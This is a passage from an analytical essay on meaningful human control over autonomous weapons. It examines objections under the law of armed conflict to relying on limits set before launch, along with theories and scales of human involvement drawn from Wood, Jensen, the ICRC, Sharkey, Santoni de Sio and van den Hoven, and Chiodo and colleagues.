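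Horowitz and Scharre likewise insisted that a usable idea of control must fit how people already use weapons. They described a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers, and computers then guide the missile, yet Horowitz and Scharre considered the pilot to be in meaningful control. In their account, operators must make informed, conscious decisions, have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, and use a tested weapon that they have trained with. A person could meet all these conditions before launch. The pilot, however, has chosen a particular target, unlike someone who sends a weapon to search map square D-14 for tanks.

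The word "disguise" is unfair to the campaigners. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in the subtitle of its report, and Wood acknowledges that these groups campaign for one openly. In a 2024 piece for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff also denied that meaningful human control had ever meant direct physical control over weapons. Article 36's original paper allowed for a single bounded attack by a well-informed commander.

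The charge is stronger as a warning about consequences. SIPRI likewise concluded that requiring a person to reason about every use of force would generally rule out autonomous weapons, but it suggested a possible exception for purely military, uncrewed targets such as missiles, rockets and drones. That exception would still allow most of the defences Wood is worried about. The acceptance of these defences is therefore weak evidence that a person need not take part in an attack on a tank, which has a crew.

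### What Wood has to assume

Wood assumes that states and companies try in good faith to obey the law and make a reasonable effort to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before using it. He reasons that there is no point in asking what control requires of people who would ignore any rule. The assumption is fair in a philosophical argument, but less helpful to treaty negotiators, who have to plan for states that set the loosest limits they can defend.

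His argument also depends on users knowing the weapon's limitations. Keeping the anti-tank weapon away from building sites works only because someone has discovered that it mistakes bulldozers for tanks. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, likewise argued that operators and commanders have to understand the weapon's functions and effects, and what else is in the target area, before they can judge whether it suits an attack. For the ICRC, this includes knowing how darkness, weather and enemy deception affect the sensors. This standard is hard to meet in war. SIPRI judged in 2020 that armed forces could use autonomous weapons safely and reliably without direct supervision only when the situation was unambiguous, the place was predictable or under their control, and the enemy could not use decoys.

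The weapon must not learn during use, because the limits that people set at launch might not suit the way it behaves an hour later. Wood excludes weapons that learn during use, and the ICRC thinks they would probably be indiscriminate by nature. Yet Wood considers the smart thermostat to be under control even though it learns as it runs. Its learning probably seems harmless because a thermostat can do little except make a room too warm or too cold. A reply beneath the 2018 blog post suggested instead that a weapon could be allowed to learn if developers had verified in advance that anything it learned would stay within legal and ethical bounds.

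Finally, the limits of place and time have to be narrow. An order to destroy every armoured vehicle in a province over the next month expresses a commander's will just as clearly as the order for D-14, but the commander can foresee far less of what will happen. Wood accepts that responsible use requires narrow limits, and that precautions will probably have to increase with the distance and time between launch and strike. He sets no maximum in hours or square kilometres, so commanders would have to judge how far ahead they can foresee the effects.

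## Why limits set before launch are said to be insufficient

A commander who controls a weapon only through limits set in advance has to foresee what the weapon might do within them. Critics raise six objections to relying on these limits alone. The commander approves a type of target without knowing which object the weapon will strike. The facts can change after launch. Nobody can fully weigh civilian harm against military advantage before knowing the circumstances. Some facts, such as whether a soldier is surrendering, require interpretation that software may be unable to provide. There may be nobody to hold responsible for a mistake. The weapon may also kill someone whom no human had considered as an individual. Better technology or tighter limits could meet some of these objections, but others would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

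### Approving a type of target

According to Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), the legal and ethical difficulties of autonomous weapons arise because sensors, rather than users, determine the exact target, time and place. A commander who sends a weapon to attack tanks has approved a description, which may cover objects the commander never considered. One tank may stand outside a museum. Another may have broken down and been abandoned beside a clinic. The commander's own side may have captured a third and be towing it away. More accurate target recognition would not protect any of them, because all three match the description.

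Defenders reply that soldiers often attack targets they have never seen. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Eric Talbot Jensen (2020) borrows an example from Merel Ekelhof. A pilot bombs an enemy position hidden by bad weather, relying on the aircraft's computers and on a targeting team, including a lawyer, that has already reviewed the target. Jensen points out that such attacks happen all the time in modern war, and that artillery crews are often in a similar position.

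But in this case, as with Horowitz and Scharre's fighter pilot, someone chose the particular target beforehand. When a weapon searches for its own targets, nobody in the chain of command has examined the one it finds. Wood's soldier who throws a grenade into a building is more like such a weapon, since perhaps nobody knows exactly who is inside, but a grenade affects one small space for an instant.

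Even so, the objection is weak by itself. The ICRC concludes only that strict limits must keep the number of possible outcomes small enough for the user to judge them all, not that every weapon of this kind is unlawful. If enemy submarines are the only vessels in a closed stretch of sea, it matters little that the commander does not know which one the weapon will find.

Approving a general description is dangerous when the area also contains things the commander would not have approved. Article 36 accepts that tighter limits can reduce the number of such things.

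### When the mix of vehicles changes

How often a weapon attacks the wrong thing depends on its surroundings as well as on how well it recognises targets. One hypothetical weapon attacks 90% of the tanks it meets and 20% of the excavators and other machines that look like tanks. It meets each vehicle once and never runs out of munitions.

With 40 tanks and 10 machines in the area, the weapon attacks 36 tanks and 2 machines on average, so about 5% of its attacks are wrong. Then most of the tanks withdraw and contractors arrive to repair the roads, so the area now has 4 tanks and 40 machines. The weapon now attacks 3.6 tanks and 8 machines on average, and 69% of its attacks are wrong. The target profile, the search area and every other parameter have not changed.

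Better recognition would help, but the improvement would have to be large. If engineers cut the chance of attacking a machine from 20% to 2%, 18% of attacks after the change would still be wrong. To bring that share back to 5%, they would have to cut the chance to 0.5%, a fortyfold reduction.

A shorter search may be easier to arrange. Suppose the change takes six hours and happens at a steady pace. The table shows the average result if the weapon met every vehicle present at a given time.

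| Hours after launch | Tanks present | Machines present | Tanks attacked | Machines attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 36 | 2 | 5% |
| 1 | 34 | 15 | 30.6 | 3 | 9% |
| 3 | 22 | 25 | 19.8 | 5 | 20% |
| 6 | 4 | 40 | 3.6 | 8 | 69% |

Switching the weapon off after an hour keeps the share of wrong attacks from rising much above 9%, but only if the change is gradual and the commander's information is fresh. An hour is too long if the tanks all leave within twenty minutes. If the commander relies on photographs taken six hours before launch, the share of wrong attacks may be 69% from the start.

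The crew could also give the weapon a rule for calling off the attack, based on how many of the large vehicles it examines match the profile. The rule can't use a count of the weapon's mistakes, because the weapon can't detect which matches are wrong. At launch, 38 of 50 vehicles would match, or 76%. Six hours later, 11.6 of 44 would match, or 26%. If the weapon surveyed the whole area before its first strike and called off the attack when fewer than 70% of the vehicles matched, no more than about 8% of its attacks would be wrong on average.

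That rule works because its author expected this kind of change. Suppose the contractors bring a new model of excavator that the weapon is as likely to attack as a tank. With 4 tanks and 40 of these excavators, 91% of the attacks would be wrong. Yet 90% of the vehicles would match the profile, a higher share than at launch, so the rule would allow the attack.

### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

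The law also requires attackers to respond to such changes. Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm. The Swedish aid organisation Diakonia explains that the parties to a conflict cannot rely exclusively on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must also take account of changes on the ground. In *Targeting people* (2019), Maya Brehm of the organisation Article 36 takes this to mean that an attacker must be able to assess the expected harm and stop the attack if it would be disproportionate.

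A commander who has launched a weapon that nobody can watch or recall is not in that position. If nobody is watching, it may never become apparent that the contractors have arrived. On a literal reading of the article, the commander could then avoid the duty by not looking. Diakonia's account rules this out, because it holds that attackers have to confirm information about civilians before every attack.

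Jensen goes through Article 57 clause by clause and finds none that requires human judgement in choosing targets. Nobody can recall a missile or an artillery shell after launch, but that does not make either unlawful. People must keep checking the facts until launch and cancel the attack if it has become unlawful. Jensen also holds that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack in response to evidence from outside or from its own sensors, and that states should test this ability before they use the weapon. On this view, the attack must stop when the facts change, but a person does not have to be the one who stops it.

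The law seems to allow attacks with shells and missiles that nobody can recall. The best explanation for why an autonomous weapon must still be able to stop is that it can spend much longer in the air. The duty exists because facts change. That reason hardly applies to a shell, which usually lands within a minute or two, but it applies fully to the Harpy, which can stay in the air for up to nine hours, according to an article that Jensen cites.

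Jensen also relies on *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law of cyber operations that he helped write as one of a group of experts. The experts concluded that the duty to take constant care of civilians requires "situational awareness at all times, not merely during the preparatory stage". Jensen applies this duty to autonomous cyber systems too, but he would let the system itself exercise the care.

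The parties must also settle when an attack begins. The ICRC acknowledges that opinions differ, but argues that each time a weapon selects and strikes something, that is a separate attack, which began when a person activated the weapon. It points out that under the rules on landmines, several duties already begin when someone lays a mine. If the attack instead began only when the weapon selected a target, there might be just seconds to cancel it. On the ICRC's reading, the commander must allow at launch for every relevant change that is reasonably foreseeable, and it seems to follow that the duty to cancel lasts for the whole search.

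This objection is stronger the longer the weapon searches. It is weak for a ten-minute search of a place the commander can see, but strong for a nine-hour search, when the commander needs either a reliable check inside the weapon or a way to stop it. Article 36 welcomes deactivation and self-destruct mechanisms but warns against treating them as a solution in themselves. A stop button protects the contractors only if someone notices that they have arrived. A scout with a radio could report their arrival, but then a person would be supervising the attack, and the commander would no longer be relying only on limits set in advance.

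### Weighing harm against advantage in advance

Suppose a tank blocks the only road to a besieged town, and destroying it would probably kill two people in a nearby house. In the morning, a relief column needs the road, so a commander might reasonably decide to strike. By the afternoon, the town has fallen and the column has turned back. The tank and the people have not moved, but destroying the tank would now achieve almost nothing. A drone above the road could count the people, but its sensors could not detect what had happened to the column thirty kilometres away.

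Proportionality compares harm with advantage, and either can change. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that the law has no pre-defined table for comparing them.

The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen quotes, argues that a machine learning system needs precisely labeled examples to learn which attacks are proportionate, and that the law is so vague that such labels can hardly exist. The vagueness may also have a purpose, since commanders who have to defend a decision later can explain how they interpreted the situation.

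In reply, Jensen relies on the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki. Courts and lawyers ask what a reasonable military commander would have done, but Kurosaki thinks this test reflects the history of the law and that lawyers could adapt it to machines. Jensen would hold weapons to the "best application possible" of the law rather than the "best application humanly possible". Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said in 2019 that there is "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". If a machine could protect civilians better than a person, more civilians would die if a person had to operate the weapon.

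That argument is serious, but it concerns a machine that can weigh harm against advantage. Jensen says it is unclear what technology will allow, and that any state using such a weapon must make sure it can apply the rule. A commander whose weapon recognises only tanks cannot use this argument as a defence.

A commander who must judge proportionality before launch can consider the worst case. If the smallest military advantage any strike might bring still outweighs the greatest civilian harm any strike might do, every possible strike is proportionate, and nobody needs to weigh them again later. This works for submarines in closed waters but fails in a town, where a strike might kill no civilians or twenty, and destroying a given tank might save a battalion or make no difference.

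A fixed threshold does not solve the problem. The commander could forbid strikes when the weapon detects more than two people near the target. But the rule would still allow two deaths to destroy an abandoned tank, which would be too many. It might also prevent a strike on a tank with three people beside it, even if the tank was about to shell a crowded hospital.

When several targets would bring a similar advantage, Article 57 also requires attackers to choose the one that puts civilians in the least danger. A weapon that strikes the first match it finds never compares targets. Jensen accepts that the choice "inherently requires judgment" and that an autonomous weapon would have to make it correctly.

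Better sensors could improve the estimate of harm, and a data link could send the weapon updates on the relief column, but something must still determine how many civilian deaths a given advantage can justify. Software that uses a formula applies its designers' judgement, while software that learns from past attacks copies the judgements of commanders who faced other cases. The objection therefore remains strong wherever civilians may be present and the advantage may change.

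### Reading a situation

Before anyone weighs harm against advantage, someone has to establish who is a lawful target. In a briefing to the UN experts, *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2016) argued that autonomous weapons could not do this reliably. Designers must specify the conditions under which a machine should act. But military orders and legal rules leave much unspecified, because soldiers are expected to work out how they apply to the situation in front of them. Suchman considers this openness a strength, since nobody can know the exact conditions of combat in advance.

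Additional Protocol I essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and Suchman finds nothing in the law that a programmer could turn into an algorithm for recognising civilians. A camera or heat sensor may detect a person without showing whether that person is fighting, wounded or surrendering. Recognising uniforms would not be enough, because many fighters today do not wear them.

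A programmer could forbid attacks on anyone with raised hands. That rule would not protect a wounded soldier who cannot lift an arm, and it would let enemy soldiers approach safely with their hands up and their rifles on their backs. More rules could cover these cases, but Suchman points out that opponents work hard to discover and defeat any assumption about how they will behave.

Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. A commander can set a 95% confidence threshold for strikes, but the weapon calculates its confidence only from the features it can measure. A soldier might doubt that a man with a rifle is a combatant because of something no designer thought of, such as two children running happily towards him.

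Testing has a related weakness. Suchman cites the computer scientist David Parnas's criticism of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1980s American plan to defend against nuclear missiles. Parnas distinguished between software that meets its specification and a specification that suits the situation. The invented weapon above still meets its specification after the contractors arrive, but the specification no longer suits the situation. Simulations can check whether software meets its specification, but engineers need repeated trials in realistic conditions or experience of real use to check whether the specification is suitable. Suchman thinks they cannot get either for complex and deadly weapons.

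Part of this objection has weakened since Suchman wrote, because it is no longer safe to assume that software cannot interpret a scene at all. Today's AI models can discuss in ordinary language what the people in a photograph seem to be doing, although nobody has written a rule for every gesture.

An image may still not show the facts that matter. The ICRC's *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 blog post that did not state the organisation's position, argued that AI handles fixed categories such as chairs and cats better than fluid ones such as friendship and enmity. Two men digging beside a road may look the same whether they are burying a bomb or mending a pipe. A soldier watching them through a drone's camera could also be wrong, but might phone someone in the village to check.

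If engineers do build a weapon that interprets scenes well, it might distinguish targets better but lose the predictability that limits set in advance depend on. A simple weapon that strikes hot, tank-shaped objects is fairly easy to predict. A weapon that assesses whether a man is surrendering may make better choices, but its user will find it harder to foresee them. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

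Tighter limits avoid most of this difficulty. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, because people in war can move and behave in too many ways for a general profile to capture. Suchman leaves aside defensive systems that react to unambiguous signals from uncrewed devices. A crewed tank falls between these cases, and it still matches its target profile when the crew is surrendering.

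### Who answers for a wrong strike

If the commander knew that the contractors were coming and launched the hypothetical weapon anyway, the commander is responsible for the eight excavators it destroyed. If nobody could have known, the strikes were an accident, as when a car turns into a street just before a shell lands there. Such accidents happened in war long before autonomous weapons existed.

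In the difficult case, several people each made a small, understandable mistake. An engineer measured the weapon's accuracy on a test range with few civilian machines. A planner assumed the result would hold everywhere. An intelligence officer knew about the road repairs but not about the weapon, and the commander trusted all three. Most crimes require intent or something close to it, so a court might convict nobody.

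Jensen denies that the law leaves any gap. Article 57 places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which Jensen takes to include commanders at every level and the people who develop, review and approve a weapon. When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland complained that this wording might burden junior soldiers with their superiors' responsibilities. According to the official commentary, a very large majority wanted one provision to cover every situation, including decisions by junior officers in close combat.

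This shows who has duties, but not that anyone has breached them when each person's mistake is excusable. Jensen therefore also cites the legal scholar Laura Dickinson, who recommends administrative measures such as inquiries, sanctions and reforms. These can work where criminal law fails because they don't require proof of a criminal state of mind. An army could also name one officer who must confirm, on the day, that the planner's assumptions still hold. Better procedures could close much of the gap. Armies also need them for ordinary bombing, where an old map can cause the same kind of shared mistake.

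However, closing the gap would not prove that limits give enough control. Wood imagines someone who fires a gun blindly into the air. That person is plainly responsible for whoever the bullets hit. Wood says the person also has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where each bullet lands, and uses that control negligently. If so, a person can be in control and fully responsible while having little influence over who dies.

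The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* calls for a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between what the user intends and what the weapon eventually does in a specific attack. A named officer who authorizes a month-long search would be responsible for it but could not provide that connection.

### A death that nobody considered

The objection from dignity applies even when nothing goes wrong. If a weapon killed an enemy soldier who was a lawful target, harmed nobody else and left no doubt about who launched it, Article 36 would still object, because it considers reducing people to objects for a weapon to sense an affront to human dignity. One reason, according to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, is that people must acknowledge the personhood of those they kill, even in war, and when a weapon picks its own target, nobody has decided whether that particular person should live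 or die.

Another philosopher, Susanne Burri, thinks calling the weapon disrespectful makes no more sense than calling a lion inconsiderate for hunting its prey. She is right about the machine, but this doesn't answer Sparrow, who criticizes the people who arranged for the soldier to die without anyone considering him.

Ordinary warfare raises a harder objection to the argument from dignity. Artillery crews have long killed people they never saw, and a pilot who bombs a barracks does not consider each soldier inside. If dignity requires someone to think about each victim, much of what armies lawfully do violates it. If thinking about the victims as a group is enough, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against the soldiers in a trench may meet that requirement. Putting a person in the loop would not necessarily help either, since an operator may see only a dot on a screen.

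The chance for mercy is still lost when nobody sees the target. A rifleman who catches an enemy soldier half dressed and running for cover may lawfully shoot him, but may also decide not to. The law doesn't require this mercy, so a commander has no legal reason to program it, and a target profile doesn't allow for it. Artillery doesn't allow for it either, so the objection is a reason to regret many kinds of killing at a distance. It supports a special rule for autonomous weapons only if one thinks that letting a machine choose the victim is worse than not seeing the victim.

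Better sensors cannot answer the objection that autonomous weapons offend human dignity, because the objection is not about accuracy. A limit can avoid it by excluding people as targets, and Article 36 wants a categorical ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A weapon that shoots down missiles over open water does not offend anyone's dignity. The case of a crewed tank is less clear, because the target profile describes a vehicle but the strike will probably kill the people inside.

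### What a perfect weapon would leave unsettled

If a weapon never mistook an excavator for a tank, noticed every surrender and stopped as soon as an attack became unlawful, the objections about changing facts and misread situations would no longer apply. Investigators would rarely have a wrong strike to explain, and it would matter much less that the commander had approved only a type of target.

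Sparrow's complaint and the disagreement about proportionality would remain even if the weapon's decisions matched those of the best commanders. Jensen holds that such a weapon would meet the legal standard, because the decision has to be right no matter who makes it. The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Testing the weapon's accuracy cannot resolve their disagreement, which is about whether the law requires a person to make the judgment.

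## What taking part in the reasoning requires of a person

Suppose an operator watches the road through the drone's camera. The operator has trained with the weapon, knows that it can mistake a tractor for a tank, and can call off a strike until a few seconds before impact. The drone finds a tank and dives. The operator sees nothing wrong on the screen, and so does not call off the strike.

A weak version of meaningful human control requires only that a person understand the weapon and be able to intervene, so this operator has done enough. A strong version also requires that someone considered what destroying this particular tank would achieve and who might be hurt, and that the strike depended on that reasoning.

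The US Department of Defense comes close to the weak version. In its directive on autonomous weapons, which Wood quotes, the department asks for systems that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on their status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The ICRC asks for similar supervision but also wants people to judge whether an attack is lawful.

Other writers require more of the person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, report that Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell require a human operator to take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. But an operator who just presses a button when a light goes on would also meet that requirement. The roboticist Noel Sharkey rules this out in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). He repeats the demand for "active cognitive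 participation in the attack" that Crootof had criticised, and adds that the person needs enough time to deliberate about the target, the need for the attack and its likely side effects.

The strong version mainly concerns what a person thinks about, and only indirectly when they think about it. A commander who studies photographs of a bunker and orders its destruction the next day has reasoned about that bunker, unlike one who has only approved a type of target.

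### Guidance control

The most developed theory of meaningful human control began as a theory of moral responsibility. In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what kind of control people need over their actions to be responsible for them, even if every action has earlier causes. Their answer, which they called guidance control, has two conditions.

One condition is that the process leading to the action must respond to reasons. Across a fairly wide range of situations, it must allow the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. A person with severe agoraphobia may see someone in trouble outside, know that helping would be right, and still be unable to leave the house. The other condition is that the process must be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing and similar manipulation. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter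 by tossing a coin has adopted that method, and can't shift responsibility for the result to the coin.

Unlike the strong version, guidance control does not require that a person could have brought about a different result. An officer might weigh everything carefully and decide to strike a tank, unaware that the software would have fired a second later anyway. Fischer and Ravizza look at how the person actually decided, so the officer can be responsible for the decision without having had any control over whether the tank survived.

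### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and turn the two conditions into design requirements. The first, which they call tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons.

To make this precise, they borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if the facts were different. Suppose an officer relies on a sensor to find out whether children are near a target, and it correctly detects none. Tracking also requires that the sensor would have detected children if they had been there. A broken sensor that never detects anyone would have given the same correct result, but it would fail this test.

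A system can do well for a long time while it tracks the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The other requirement, tracing, is that at least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. The driver may be too drunk to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink before driving.

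The same person must understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use. In one of the paper's examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for how it is used. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The weapon is outside meaningful human control, even though nobody meant to misuse it and the two groups together knew every relevant fact.

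### Can good design take the person's place?

Neither requirement obliges a person to reason about each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that control does not depend on closeness in space or time, and that the reasons a system tracks can be those of its designers or of legislators. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* likewise bases control less on a causal link than on how closely a system's behaviour varies with people's reasons and goals.

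People can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot handle cyclists safely may still be under meaningful human control on a road closed to cyclists. Wood's commander does much the same by sending the anti-tank weapon over farmland at night.

A system can track human reasons even while overriding the person using it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, retells an example by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio in which Lucy takes the wheel of her self-driving car because she feels like driving. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes back control. It tracks the more general reason to travel safely by overriding what Lucy is doing at that moment.

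So tracking does not entail active participation, but in 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that existing robots could not meet the tracking requirement without it in unstructured surroundings. Mark Roorda had argued that commanders keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed that a person need not be present for the attack, but doubted that commanders would understand such weapons well enough, or feel responsible enough for them, just because a procedure required it. Better machines and training could answer both doubts.

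Kozlovski raises the difficulty that reasons often fail to single out a best option, which better machines would not change. Someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, without the two being exactly equal. A doctor with one organ and two patients may have good reasons to give it to either. If designers attach a number to every reason, the software will always produce a winner, but the numbers may be more precise than the reasons. Kozlovski suggests that software might detect such cases and flag them for a person, but leaves the remedy to later research.

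Judgements of proportionality are often like this, as with the headquarters under the apartment block. A well-designed system could rule out strikes that no reasonable commander would order. In the remaining cases someone still has to choose, either at the time or by writing a rule beforehand without knowing the case. This is a good argument for the strong version wherever the reasons are closely balanced, which they are not when a missile is heading for a crowded ship.

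### Must a weapon respond to reasons at all?

Wood thinks weapons do not meet the tracking requirement and do not need to. In his view, international law never requires a weapon to track reasons, because weapons execute processes and do not make decisions. He says he controls his thermostat even though it does not respond to the risk that a colleague may fall ill in a cold room. He adds that if a shooter lacked control whenever the exact point of impact was uncertain, a gust of wind would be enough to remove meaningful human control.

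Much of this objection depends on whether the weapon alone has to track reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators as part of the system. A rifle can't respond to reasons, but a soldier with a rifle can allow for the wind and hold fire when a child appears. They also require only a reasonable threshold of reliability, so an occasional gust is not a counterexample.

The thermostat example is harder to answer, because Wood seems to have been in control even though he and his thermostat together failed to allow for the colleague. But the colleague might announce the visit at noon, hours after Wood's last chance to change the setting. Wood would then still control the thermostat in his sense of the word, since it would be doing what he set it to do, but he would no longer control whether the room would be safe for his visitor.

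A commander is in the same position when the relief column turns back after the weapon is launched. Someone who understands why the attack has become pointless must be able to act on that understanding, even though the weapon need not share it. If nothing is likely to make the attack pointless during a short search, a setting made beforehand can be enough.

### Five levels of control

Sharkey describes a person's part in an attack more practically, using a five-level scale adapted from research on how people supervise machines. Amoroso and Tamburrini build on this scale in two versions of their proposal, *Filling the Empty Box* (2019) and a longer report for Sharkey's organisation, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They change the wording slightly, and the two versions differ in their conclusions about the middle of the scale.

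| Level | What the person and the program do | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | Required by default |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person deliberates | Required by default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | Possible exception for targets planned in advance, or where there are no civilians |
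| 4 | A program selects a target and attacks unless a person stops it | Unacceptable | Possible exception for purely defensive systems |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Sharkey bases his verdicts on a distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. When people think automatically, they accept the first explanation that fits and overlook what it leaves out. They may take a man firing a rifle for an enemy fighter when he is shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats. A person needs spare time and attention to look around and notice the wolf.

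This is why Sharkey rejects level 3, even though a person has the final word there. People tend to accept a single proposed target, and experiments on automation bias have examined this tendency. Level 4 has the same problem, and the attack also goes ahead if the person hesitates, even though the law requires attackers to presume that someone is a civilian when in doubt. Even a list of targets can mislead, because an operator in a hurry may take the one at the top.

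The line between levels 2 and 3 is less firm than the scale implies. An operator who has two seconds to pick one of three tanks probably thinks less than one who has ten minutes, a map and a radio to decide about a single tank. Sharkey accepts level 2 if the operator really deliberates, but does not accept level 3 on the same condition. The levels describe how a system divides the work between person and machine, which affects how much the person is likely to reason but doesn't determine it.

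### A default with agreed exceptions

If Sharkey's verdicts were applied to every weapon, they would rule out the missile defences that many critics of autonomous weapons accept. Amoroso and Tamburrini think most definitions of meaningful human control make this kind of mistake because they look for one formula for all weapons. They find the opposite fault in a Dutch proposal that commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. Planning may provide enough control when the target's position is known, but not when a munition loiters while the situation below it changes.

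They require a person to deliberate about the target or choose it from several, unless states have agreed internationally on an exception. Each exception would be an if-then rule. The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, what it attacks, where it operates, and how it works. The "then" part gives the level of control that the weapon needs. For example, if a system has only defensive functions, a person must supervise it and be able to override it. They apply this rule to Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which shoot down incoming rockets and shells.

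Approving a single target could be enough when planners have already chosen it, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also require at least this level of control for robot sentries such as the SGR-A1, which South Korea deployed along its demilitarised zone. No civilians should be there, but someone still has to check whether a soldier in front of the gun is wounded or surrendering. Amoroso and Tamburrini want more human control over weapons that loiter, learn or operate in swarms, because their behaviour is harder to predict.

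The choice of level depends on three roles that Amoroso and Tamburrini think people must keep. A person has to act as a fail-safe and prevent a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. A person has to be accountable if the weapon breaks the law. And a moral agent, not a machine, has to make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers.

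These roles require different amounts of participation. The weak version may be enough for the role of fail-safe, which an alert supervisor with a working stop button can fill. Accountability requires more, because it is unfair to blame a supervisor who could not have known that anything was wrong. Only the role of moral agent clearly requires the strong version, since a person who lets an attack proceed may not have decided that it should happen.

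Missile defence is therefore a good exception, since it usually leaves little for a moral agent to decide. But Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, word the exception too broadly. They extend it to systems that defend human-occupied sites or vehicles, including Phalanx, which can also fire at crewed aircraft. SIPRI's suggested exception for uncrewed targets would fit their reasoning better.

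Their refusal to allow any exception at level 5 is too strict in at least one situation. Suppose a commander can see six enemy tanks in an otherwise empty field and launches a weapon that will reach them within a minute and pick one. The commander could consider every possible target before launch, so the strong version seems satisfied even though nobody takes part afterwards.

### One approval or many questions

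A scale of levels shows who acts last, but not how often a person's thinking enters the process. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes this using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, and continue with the answer. In the paper's model, the outside source is a person.

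They count a question as real only if different answers leave different sets of possible results. If every answer leads to the same place, the person has no influence. Write *x* for the information the program starts with, and *f* for whatever turns a question into the person's answer. Their three main arrangements are then:

- In trivial monitoring, the program asks no real questions. It works out a result *g(x)*, which the person can stop but not change.
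- In an endpoint action, the program works out one real question *q(x)*, and the person's answer, *f(q(x))*, is the result. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
- In an involved interaction, the program asks a question, uses the answer to work out the next one, and may go on like this for as long as it needs. The result can depend on all the answers. This is a Turing reduction.

Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a route planner. It can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, or several to choose from. Or it can involve the driver from the start in deciding where and when to travel and how many stops to make.

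A targeting program could work in the same three ways. It might propose one tank, or list three. In an involved interaction, it might ask the operator what the attack is meant to achieve, be told that a relief column needs the road opened, and propose the tank blocking the road. If the operator then replied that the column had turned back, the program would have to start again. If the operator only gave a single approval at the end, they might never discover that the proposal depended on the road still mattering.

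For this reason the paper favours involved interaction where possible. Each question also reveals something about what the program is doing, so one large opaque calculation becomes several smaller ones. But investigators then find it harder to work out which answer, or which step of the program, led to a mistake. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable. An army could reduce it by making one named officer responsible for the final decision, though that would not reveal where the mistake arose.

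The model is theoretical and leaves out much that matters for control. For example, it treats answering twenty yes-or-no questions, fixed in advance, as equivalent to making one choice from a list of all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations of answers, although a person could manage the questions but not the list.

The model also treats the person as a source of answers, regardless of how they reach them. Chiodo and colleagues explicitly allow for someone who is tired, inconsistent or guided by a coin toss. Their classification can therefore identify where a person's reasoning could affect the result, but it does not show whether the person reasons at all.

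For a weapon, the real questions also have to be about the critical functions, and counting them doesn't show whether they are. A program could prompt an operator to choose which warhead to use, which direction to approach from and how long to wait. All three choices would change the attack, but the operator would never have considered whether to attack at all.

Finally, the model's possible results do not include stopping. That makes sense for a route planner, since a driver who rejects the only route still cannot reach the destination, but in an attack stopping may be the best result. An operator who studies a proposed target for ten minutes and rejects it has decided whether people live, yet under the model this is trivial monitoring. "Trivial" is a poor description of that decision, although Chiodo and colleagues do call the power to stop a crucial safety role.

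### How to tell whether someone took part

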